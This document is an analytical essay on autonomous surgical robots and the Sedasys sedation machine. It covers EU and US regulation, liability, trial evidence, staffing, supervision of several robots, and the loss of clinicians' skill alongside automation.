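In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Notified bodies, which are private organisations supervised by national authorities, assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Every device needs a clinical evaluation, but the manufacturer may be able to base it on data from an equivalent product. Devices in class III, the highest-risk class, generally need their own clinical investigation.

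The regulation does not use levels of autonomy either, though one of its classification rules comes close. It puts a treatment device in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in a defibrillator that decides whether to give a shock. A robot that assessed tissue and chose its next cut might fall under this rule, depending largely on whether recognising a bile duct counts as diagnosis.

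The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device or part of one, if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Most surgical robots with AI would qualify. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias. A stop button alone would therefore not be enough if the surgeon could not tell when to press it.

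The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Manufacturers need to check which version is in force. Under the exemption, the oversight duty would apply to surgical robots only as far as device law adopted it.

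Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It still uses its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which derive from older EU rules. It also accepts many devices that have a CE mark, so a robot approved in the EU can often reach British hospitals without a separate full assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation.

Manufacturers in all these markets can use IEC 80601-2-77, an international safety standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment, as part of their evidence. It covers hazards such as unintended movement and loss of control. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, the report that divides autonomy into four functions, offers guidance but does not set a threshold that devices must meet.

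### Who answers for harm at each level

Khanna and colleagues ask whether the surgeon, hospital or manufacturer should be responsible for an autonomous robot's error, but do not settle the question. No statute in the United States or the EU divides liability by level of autonomy. Under the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products, responsibility would probably fall roughly as follows:

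| Level | Surgeon | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decisions and movements | Training, staffing and maintenance | Faulty equipment and missing warnings |
| 2 and 3 | Choice of patient and plan, protection of nearby tissue, failure to stop a visible error | The same, plus a team able to finish by hand | The same, plus errors in planning, registration or execution |
| 4 and 5 | Decision to use the robot, response to a request for help | The same, plus monitoring of results | Most decisions and movements during the operation |

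Several parties can be liable for one injury. In 2017 the Washington State Supreme Court ruled that Intuitive had a duty to warn hospitals that bought the da Vinci about its dangers, and that warning the surgeon was not enough.

In the United States, the review route also affects whether a patient can sue the manufacturer. The Supreme Court allowed state-law claims that a 510(k) device was unsafe in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), but it held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most such claims. Moving level 4 robots to premarket approval would therefore mean that they are better tested, but it would weaken patients' claims against the company whose software made the decisions. Congress could change this and should consider doing so before such robots arrive.

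The EU is moving in the other direction. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a product defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove. That could help someone injured by a learned policy whose behaviour even its developers struggle to explain.

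### Is the surgeon's approval enough?

Lee and colleagues point out that current level 2 and 3 robots manage risk by having the surgeon review and choose what the robot will do. They think this may be adequate for today's machines but not for more autonomous ones. It already has gaps with today's machines, as a knee operation shows:

- **Wrong implant size.** The surgeon can see this in the plan and has the training to judge it, so it is fair to hold the surgeon responsible.
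- **Poor registration.** The plan looks correct. The surgeon can test a few points on the bone, but depends on the manufacturer for the accuracy of the rest.
- **A marker that slips during cutting.** This happens after approval. The surgeon can stop the robot only if the display or the bone reveals the error in time.
- **A fault in the cutting software.** No review of the plan would reveal it.

Approval justifies assigning the surgeon a share of the responsibility only in the first case, and perhaps a smaller share in the second. Treating the signature as acceptance of everything that follows would suit manufacturers and give them less reason to prevent the other errors.

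The quality of the surgeon's review also matters. A surgeon who has accepted 200 good plans may only glance at the next one, much as the pharmacist at UCSF recognised the number he expected. The FDA requires manufacturers to provide adequate training programmes but does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training, so it relies on a safeguard whose quality it does not check. Before clearance, a company could give surgeons a set of plans, some containing realistic errors, and report how many errors they caught. This test would cost little and show whether surgeons' approval is an effective safeguard.

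A learned policy like SRT-H produces no detailed plan. Asking the surgeon to sign before the operation would therefore make them responsible without telling them anything about how the robot would move.

### Evidence for a first human trial of a learned policy

In the United States, researchers testing a high-risk device in patients need an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. According to Case Western Reserve University, the exemption lets them use an unapproved device to collect data for a later application. No agreed standard defines how much evidence a learned surgical policy needs before it is tested in patients. Researchers, clinicians and companies who met in December 2025 identified standard evaluation methods and regulatory pathways as critical gaps (Wachs, 2026, *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*).

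Published proposals agree on parts of an answer. Khanna and colleagues call for common measures of performance, trials focused on patient outcomes, and protocols for taking over from a failed robot. The workshop report recommends realistic simulators for rare events and test tasks based on clinical needs. The IDEAL framework, a widely used scheme for evaluating new operations, starts with a handful of patients and moves to larger studies and randomised trials only after the technique has stopped changing.

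The first patients cannot provide much evidence of safety. In a trial of 20 people, a robot that seriously injures 5% of patients would have a 36% chance of injuring nobody (0.95²⁰). Most of the evidence therefore has to come from earlier tests, which should measure the surgeon and robot together. If a robot makes a dangerous movement in 5% of operations and supervising surgeons stop 90% of these movements in time, it would injure 0.5% of patients (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005). To bring the injury rate below 0.3%, the surgeons would have to stop more than 94% of the dangerous movements.

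For a robot that clips and cuts the tubes of a gallbladder, a reasonable application would include:

1. **One fixed version of the software**, with every test repeated after retraining.
2. **Operations on living animals**, including breathing, bleeding and unusual anatomy, with every attempt reported and not just the successful ones.
3. **A handover test**, in which the robot fails without warning and the surgeon has to take over and finish safely.
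4. **Independent protections** that can stop the instruments even if the policy keeps issuing commands.
5. **A list of patients the robot must not treat**, and evidence that the team can identify them before it starts.

In the first patients, the robot could place a single clip, with the surgeon confirming the tube beforehand and checking the clip before anyone cuts. Clipping is a sensible first task because a surgeon can usually remove or add a clip, while a cut duct needs repair. The trial should stop after a defined event, such as a clip on the wrong tube, even if the surgeon corrects it in time, because counting only injuries would make the robot look safer than it is.

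Patients should also be told what is still unknown about the procedure. Germany's highest civil court required this in the ROBODOC case, and it is especially important when the robot's control policy has been used only on pigs. The consent form should state whether the surgeon or the robot will control each step, and how many times the robot has done that step in living tissue.

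## Who is still needed in the operating room

A first trial of a learned surgical policy would need a surgeon ready to take over, so it would not reduce staffing. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed its Sedasys machine to reduce staffing from the start. It sedated patients during endoscopy, an examination of the gut with a camera on a flexible tube, so that no anaesthetist had to be in the room. Ethicon withdrew it in 2016, less than two years after the first US hospital began using it routinely.

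### How Sedasys worked

Sedasys gave propofol, a sedative that acts fast and wears off within minutes. Slightly too much can stop breathing, and the US label restricts propofol to people trained in general anaesthesia. Doctors who wanted to use it for an endoscopy therefore had to bring in an anaesthetist, who in the United States may be a doctor or a specialised nurse. Without one, a nurse gave midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid painkiller.

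FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine let a doctor and nurse without that training use propofol:

1. The clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate.
2. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient by sound and vibration to squeeze a handset, and limited dose increases if the patient was slow to respond.
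3. If the blood's oxygen saturation fell to 92%, it paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate.
4. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell much further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

The machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it. A clinician could also press a button to give a small extra dose, and during an alarm the machine warned against this but did not prevent it. In the main trial, staff gave extra doses in 77% of colonoscopies, so they still had much of the responsibility for avoiding an overdose.

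### Refusal in 2010, approval in 2013

That trial took place at eight US centres in 2007. It randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid.

| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% for more than 15 seconds, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| The same, upper endoscopy | 12% | 17% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 min | 6.3 min |
| Sedation deeper than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

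Patients on Sedasys kept their oxygen levels up better during colonoscopy and woke sooner than the comparison group. But more of them became too deeply sedated, and some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle, though with only 17 cases this difference could be due to chance. The trial had no group sedated by anaesthetists, whom the machine would replace, so it could not show whether the machine was as safe as they are.

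In 2009, an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to approve Sedasys, Ethicon's computer-assisted propofol sedation system, with conditions, but the FDA rejected it the following year. The agency did not want to let more people give propofol when some patients had become too deeply sedated and nobody had tested whether Ethicon's proposed training would prepare staff to rescue them. The company appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reports that the company later dropped the appeal and the FDA agreed to reconsider the application.

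The FDA approved the Sedasys sedation machine in May 2013 for fairly healthy adults having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy. An anaesthetist no longer had to be in the room, but someone trained in general anaesthesia had to be on site for emergencies. The trained nurse managing the sedation could have no other task during the procedure.

The FDA also ordered two follow-up studies to decide whether hospitals could drop the requirement for an anaesthetist on site. One was to record how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond could keep the requirement in place. The other was to enrol 7,430 patients and show that anaesthetists had to step in for no more than one in 1,000. The alarm study would have assessed the supervisors as well as the machine, which regulators have rarely required for surgical robots.

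### The anaesthetists' objections and the cost comparison

The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that a computer-assisted anesthesia device had too little safety data, was limited in measuring oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The last concern is the most serious, because the device can stop the drug but cannot open a blocked airway. In *Automation and Anesthesia*, Ready (2015) reports that Karen Sibert, an anaesthesiologist in Los Angeles, expected the device to work well in routine cases but worried about fast-moving complications with no specialist in the room.

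Anaesthetists also had income to lose, but not all of them opposed automation. John Pawlowski, who directed thoracic anaesthesia at a Boston hospital, told Ready that people react less well in the third hour of a procedure than in the first. Once approval seemed likely, the society stopped trying to block the machine and wrote guidelines for its use.

The Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015) puts the cost of Sedasys at $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with anaesthesia fees of up to $2,000. This comparison overstates the saving, because many patients would otherwise have had midazolam from a nurse, with no anaesthesia fee, and the hospital still needed an anaesthetist nearby.

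The potential national saving was still large. Soeren Mattke of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues found that more than two thirds of anaesthesia services in endoscopy went to low-risk patients, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. Ethicon helped pay for the study.

### A year of colonoscopies in Seattle

Virginia Mason in Seattle was the first US hospital to use Sedasys routinely. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,677 colonoscopies there between September 2014 and August 2015. Patients spent an average of 31 minutes in the recovery room, compared with 46 minutes for midazolam patients the year before. Overtime for recovery staff fell by 32%, which saved more than $14,000 a month.

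Two patients briefly needed help breathing through a mask (mask ventilation). In one case the doctor called an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to step in. Lin and colleagues report no serious events related to sedation, but their own definition includes mask ventilation, so these two cases should count. No patient needed an emergency breathing tube or suffered permanent injury from sedation, which suggests that the true rate of these outcomes is below about one in 900.

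These are good results for low-risk patients. The study could not compare complications with the previous year's because nobody had collected usable data on them. Five of its authors had been consultants for the manufacturer.

### Why Sedasys failed

Johnson & Johnson announced the withdrawal in March 2016. *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* (Gapinski) reports that the company said it wanted to focus on faster-growing products, and that it had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business a month earlier. That explains why the company dropped a poorly selling product but leaves the cause of the poor sales unexplained.

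The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes the failure of Sedasys to a lack of demand, caused by anaesthesiologists' opposition and the narrow range of permitted procedures. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* also reports strong resistance from the profession. This opposition probably delayed approval and helped keep its terms narrow. It explains the later poor sales less well, because hospitals could buy the machine despite the profession's objections. At Virginia Mason, the anaesthesiologists supported the machine because there were too few of them to meet the demand for sedation.

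Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's design. It could not deepen sedation by itself, its dosing schedule was too slow for short upper endoscopies, and it could offer only moderate sedation when many patients and doctors wanted deeper sedation. A reporter in Toledo, Ohio, watched nurses repeatedly tell a patient to take a deep breath because the machine's limits were stricter than an anaesthetist's would probably have been. These limits made the machine safer but less convenient. Its design is a good explanation for disappointment with upper endoscopy, but a weaker one for colonoscopy, where staff in Seattle liked the machine.

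Payment seems the most important reason. Lin and colleagues point out that US endoscopy practices had strong financial incentives to keep using anaesthetists. If an insurer pays the anaesthetist separately, a clinic that switches to a machine takes on a new cost while the insurer keeps the saving. A recall in May 2015, after unapproved disinfectants damaged the control unit's plastic, probably also hurt sales. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

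After Virginia Mason lost Sedasys, its nurses began giving propofol with ordinary infusion pumps, following the same dosing and safety rules. They had treated more than 200 patients this way by the time Lin and colleagues wrote their paper. The hospital evidently wanted propofol without an anaesthetist more than it wanted automation. Mattke had called Sedasys "a patch" around the restriction on the drug's label, which seems accurate for this hospital.

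### The camera holder

In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera while the surgeon works with both hands. AESOP, a robot arm that the FDA cleared in 1993, held the camera instead, but the surgeon still had to direct it, at first with a hand or foot control and later by voice. EndoAssist, a similar British robot, followed the surgeon's head movements. In a randomised trial that Aiono and colleagues published in 2002, gallbladder removals took several minutes less on average with EndoAssist than with a human camera holder.

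People still hold the camera in many operations, more than 30 years after the introduction of AESOP, a robotic camera holder. One likely reason is that the assistant also does other work, such as pulling tissue aside or helping when the patient bleeds. The camera holder is also often a trainee, who costs the hospital little extra and learns the operation by watching it closely.

Newer robots point the camera automatically. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% of the studies dealt with the camera. Most reported less work for the surgeon, and several reported shorter tasks. In one experiment with ten people, a camera that adapted to the phase of the task cut the time by about a quarter.

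None of the 32 studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed involved patients. Researchers used artificial anatomy in 62% of them and simulators or tissue removed from the body in the rest. Colan and colleagues also excluded 41 papers that did not report how the robot affected the people using it, which is a large gap in research on machines meant to help surgeons.

In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-holding robot in living pigs. The robot follows the instruments by itself, but the surgeon can move the camera at any time by gripping a handle. Sensors in the handle check that a hand is gripping it, so an accidental bump should not shift the view. Handover is much easier than with a robot that cuts, because the surgeon only has to grab the camera.

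In 2025, surgeons at Clínica Las Condes in Santiago, Chile, removed a patient's gallbladder with MARS, a robot from the US company Levita Magnetics, while AI software guided the camera to keep the instruments in view. The title of the company's announcement, *Levita Magnetics Announces World's First AI-Guided Autonomous Surgery with MARS Platform*, published by Surgical Robotics Technology, is misleading because only the camera was autonomous. US regulators had not cleared this function at the time.

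Ricardo Funke, the clinic's chief of surgery, said that such autonomy could reduce staffing needs. But he said that MARS already let him control the camera without an assistant. The earlier, surgeon-controlled robot had therefore already replaced the camera holder, and the AI saved the surgeon some effort in this operation. The announcement includes no figures for team size, operating time or complications.

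### The bedside assistant

Other researchers have begun to automate the assistant's work with thread. When a surgeon sews a long wound, an assistant grasps the loose thread after each stitch, pulls it tight and lets go. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a low-cost robot arm to do this from 160 demonstrations, totaling less than an hour of recordings. They chose the task because it is repetitive and less risky than placing the stitches.

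Four learned policies each made 20 attempts to grasp a thread on a silicone pad. The best succeeded 15 times and the worst ten, and most failures came from misjudging depth. When the best policy worked with a surgeon who was sewing, they completed 92% of the stitches. In that test the surgeon handed the thread to the robot, which probably made the task easier.

A human assistant who missed the thread in one stitch out of 12 would be annoying but not dangerous. The bigger obstacle to replacing the assistant is the range of the job. A hospital that automated only thread handling would still need someone to change instruments, apply suction and, if necessary, move the robot away quickly so that the surgeon can open the patient.

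### Nurses and technicians

Robots have so far changed the work of nurses and technicians more than they have reduced it. Anastasia Sergeeva and colleagues studied a da Vinci team for 25 months and described in 2020 how tasks moved between people and new specialisations emerged. Bedside staff had to notice what the surgeon at the console could no longer feel or see.

Ken Catchpole and colleagues observed 89 robotic operations and counted 9.6 disruptions an hour, mostly from problems with coordination, communication, equipment and training. The study had no comparison with conventional surgery, and some of these disruptions would have happened without a robot. The findings still show how much work the team does to keep a robotic operation going.

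Operating time does not consistently fall either. In ROLARR, a randomised trial of 471 patients with rectal cancer, robotic operations took about 37 minutes longer on average than conventional keyhole surgery (298 minutes against 261). Some of the surgeons were still gaining experience with the robot, and later teams may be faster. But a longer operation occupies the whole team, so replacing one assistant with a robot could still increase total staff hours. At these durations, reducing a team from five people to four would lower the total from about 21.8 staff hours to 19.9. Removing one person from a team of eight would leave the total almost unchanged, and with a larger team it would rise.

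Sedasys provides the clearest evidence of a saving, which was in the recovery room. Overtime fell in Seattle, and the Toledo hospital was considering cutting a recovery-room nursing shift because patients left after about 15 minutes. The Toledo hospital also hoped to add two or three colonoscopies to a day of 15. This was mostly due to the drug, propofol, since patients also wake quickly when an anaesthetist gives it.

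### Could one surgeon supervise several robots?

The largest saving would come from having one surgeon watch several operations. No published trial appears to have tested this with autonomous surgical robots. The closest evidence comes from doctors who already divide their attention between operating rooms.

Michael Burns and colleagues (2022) analysed almost 579,000 operations at 23 US hospitals where anaesthesiologists supervised other anaesthesia staff. When one anaesthesiologist covered between three and four operations at a time, 5.75% of patients died or had a major complication, compared with 5.06% when they covered one to two. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but busy hospitals may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, it means about one extra death or major complication for every 145 patients, even though a trained person stayed with each of them.

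Surgeons sometimes run two operations that partly overlap. Eric Sun and colleagues (2019) compared overlapping with separate operations among 66,430 procedures and found no significant difference in deaths or complications overall. But high-risk patients did worse when operations overlapped, and overlapping operations took about half an hour longer. Overlap may therefore be acceptable when the surgeon can plan which parts to attend, but a robot could need the surgeon's help at any moment.

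A simple calculation shows how the risk grows. Suppose each robot needs the surgeon's full attention for a proportion *p* of the time, independently of the others. If the surgeon supervises *k* robots, the chance that at least one of the others already needs the surgeon when a robot calls for help is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

If a surgeon supervises four robots and each needs attention 5% of the time, about one call in seven comes while the surgeon is busy with another robot (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). A short wait may be harmless if the robot can hold still, but not if an artery is bleeding. Current robots would need attention far more often. In pigs, STAR's operator had to reposition the tool for a third of the stitches and could not have left for another room.

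The calculation also depends on the robot always alerting the surgeon when something is wrong. Learned policies sometimes continue without warning, and a surgeon watching four screens is less likely to notice the problem but might still be liable for any resulting injury.

### Trainees who watch the robot

Surgeons learn by doing a little more of each operation as they gain experience. Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology, described in *Shadow Learning* (2019) how robots had disrupted this training. He spent two years observing robotic and open surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

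In open surgery, the senior surgeon needed an assistant's help, so trainees took part from the beginning. A surgeon at a robot's console controls all the instruments alone, and trainees have often spent most of the operation watching. Only a minority became competent at robotic surgery. They specialised in it early, which reduced their general training, practised at length with simulators and videos, and operated with less supervision than the rules required.

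Beane studied what people did and what they said about it, but he did not measure how well the trainees operated or what happened to their patients. Large teaching hospitals may also not be typical, and training has changed since he collected his data, with more simulators and formal assessment. His account of the basic problem is still convincing because the problem follows from the machine's design. If one person can control every instrument, the trainee takes part only when the senior surgeon chooses to give up control, which usually slows the operation.

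More autonomy would make the problem worse. The senior surgeon still gets practice at a da Vinci console, but with an autonomous robot, perhaps neither the senior surgeon nor the trainee would operate.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

A study from Poland suggests that experienced doctors may lose skill too. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. The doctors then used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI.

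In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. This drop of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Inexperience does not explain it, because all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

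The study did not randomly choose which doctors gained experience with AI, so something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, about three quarters more than in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection with AI was only 25.3%, lower than without AI in the earlier period. Since most trials have found that such software increases detection, this low rate suggests that the workload or the patients had changed too.

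Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have become less attentive without the software rather than less able, in which case they might recover quickly. The study is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline. It also examined how well doctors look for growths, and nobody knows whether a surgeon's hand skills would fade at the same rate.

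### Why a supervisor may be less able to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the situations it cannot handle. These are usually the hardest ones, and people have had less practice because they no longer do the routine work.

In the ROBODOC trial by Honl and colleagues, surgeons had to finish 18% of the robotic hip operations by hand. They were in good practice because they were also doing conventional hip replacements for the other half of the trial. At that failure rate, a surgeon who supervised 100 robotic operations a year and did no others would operate by hand 18 times a year. If engineers reduced the failures to 1%, the surgeon would do so only once a year, with little warning, on a patient whose operation had already gone wrong.

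The better robot is probably still safer overall, because it fails in 17 fewer operations. But if the surgeon handles each failure worse, safety will improve less than the failure rate does. The decline in the surgeon's handling could also go unnoticed for years, because hospitals would have few takeovers to judge it by.

Hospitals could require supervising surgeons to do a minimum number of operations by hand and to practise takeovers on simulators. Both would use up some of the time the robot saves. If the robot gave better results, manual operations would also be ethically difficult, because some patients would have a worse operation so that their surgeon could stay in practice. Simulators would avoid this problem, but someone would have to show that practising on them prepares surgeons for a real takeover.

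### The shortage of surgeons

In 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges projected that the United States would be short of 13,500 to 86,000 doctors by 2036, including 10,100 to 19,900 in surgical specialties. The wide ranges reflect different assumptions about retirement, training and demand. The association represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, which benefit from more funding for training. Its projections also predate much of the recent progress in AI.

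In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that the world needed 143 million more operations each year, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. That estimate is now old, but the shortage helps explain why many engineers see robots as a way to provide surgery that patients would otherwise not get.

Michael Yip, a senior researcher on a study of surgeon-controlled humanoid robots, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Humanoid robot team shows promise for surgery* that remotely controlled and autonomous humanoids could bring surgery to remote communities and disaster areas. They could also fetch instruments and clean the operating room. Yip describes his goal as humans and robots working side by side, and he does not predict an operating room without people.

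### Will robots replace surgeons?

In April 2025, Elon Musk predicted that robots would surpass good surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five. He has a financial interest in this prediction, since his company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot. He pointed out that another of his companies, Neuralink, uses a robot to insert electrodes into the brain because people cannot do it fast or precisely enough. That robot does do something no surgeon can, but human surgeons still open the skull and deal with complications.

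A better argument for replacement is that software can improve quickly and every robot can use the improved version at once, while each surgeon has to train for years. Robots also don't tire. If learned policies progress as fast in surgery as AI has in other fields, forecasts based on today's robots will soon look too cautious.

Most researchers in the field expect robots to assist teams led by people. The workshop report by Wachs concludes that autonomy in medicine will be incremental and centred on humans. Colan and colleagues argue that a robot needs a person's judgement as well as its own precision because patients vary and operations take unexpected turns. Kirk Shelley, an anaesthesiologist at Yale, told Ready that automated anaesthesia would always need "a smart guy in the hallway if something goes wrong". Many of these people are clinicians or work closely with them, so they have an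 interest in the outcome.

The evidence favours the view that surgeons will still be needed in the operating room for the next several years, because no robot has completed a whole soft-tissue operation on a patient by itself, and experimental robots depend on people for preparation, instrument changes and rescue. The claim that surgeons will always be needed is harder to defend, because they may become unnecessary for a few short, standardised procedures well before they do for cancer surgery or trauma.

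Robotic assistance could still relieve shortages in hospitals that have surgeons, for example by freeing an assistant for another operation or letting a tired surgeon work longer. It would help much less in places without a surgeon, because a supervised robot needs someone nearby who can finish the operation by hand, just as Sedasys needed an anaesthetist in the building. A rural hospital without a surgeon would have to use the robot without that backup, which would require far stronger evidence of safety than any robot has today.
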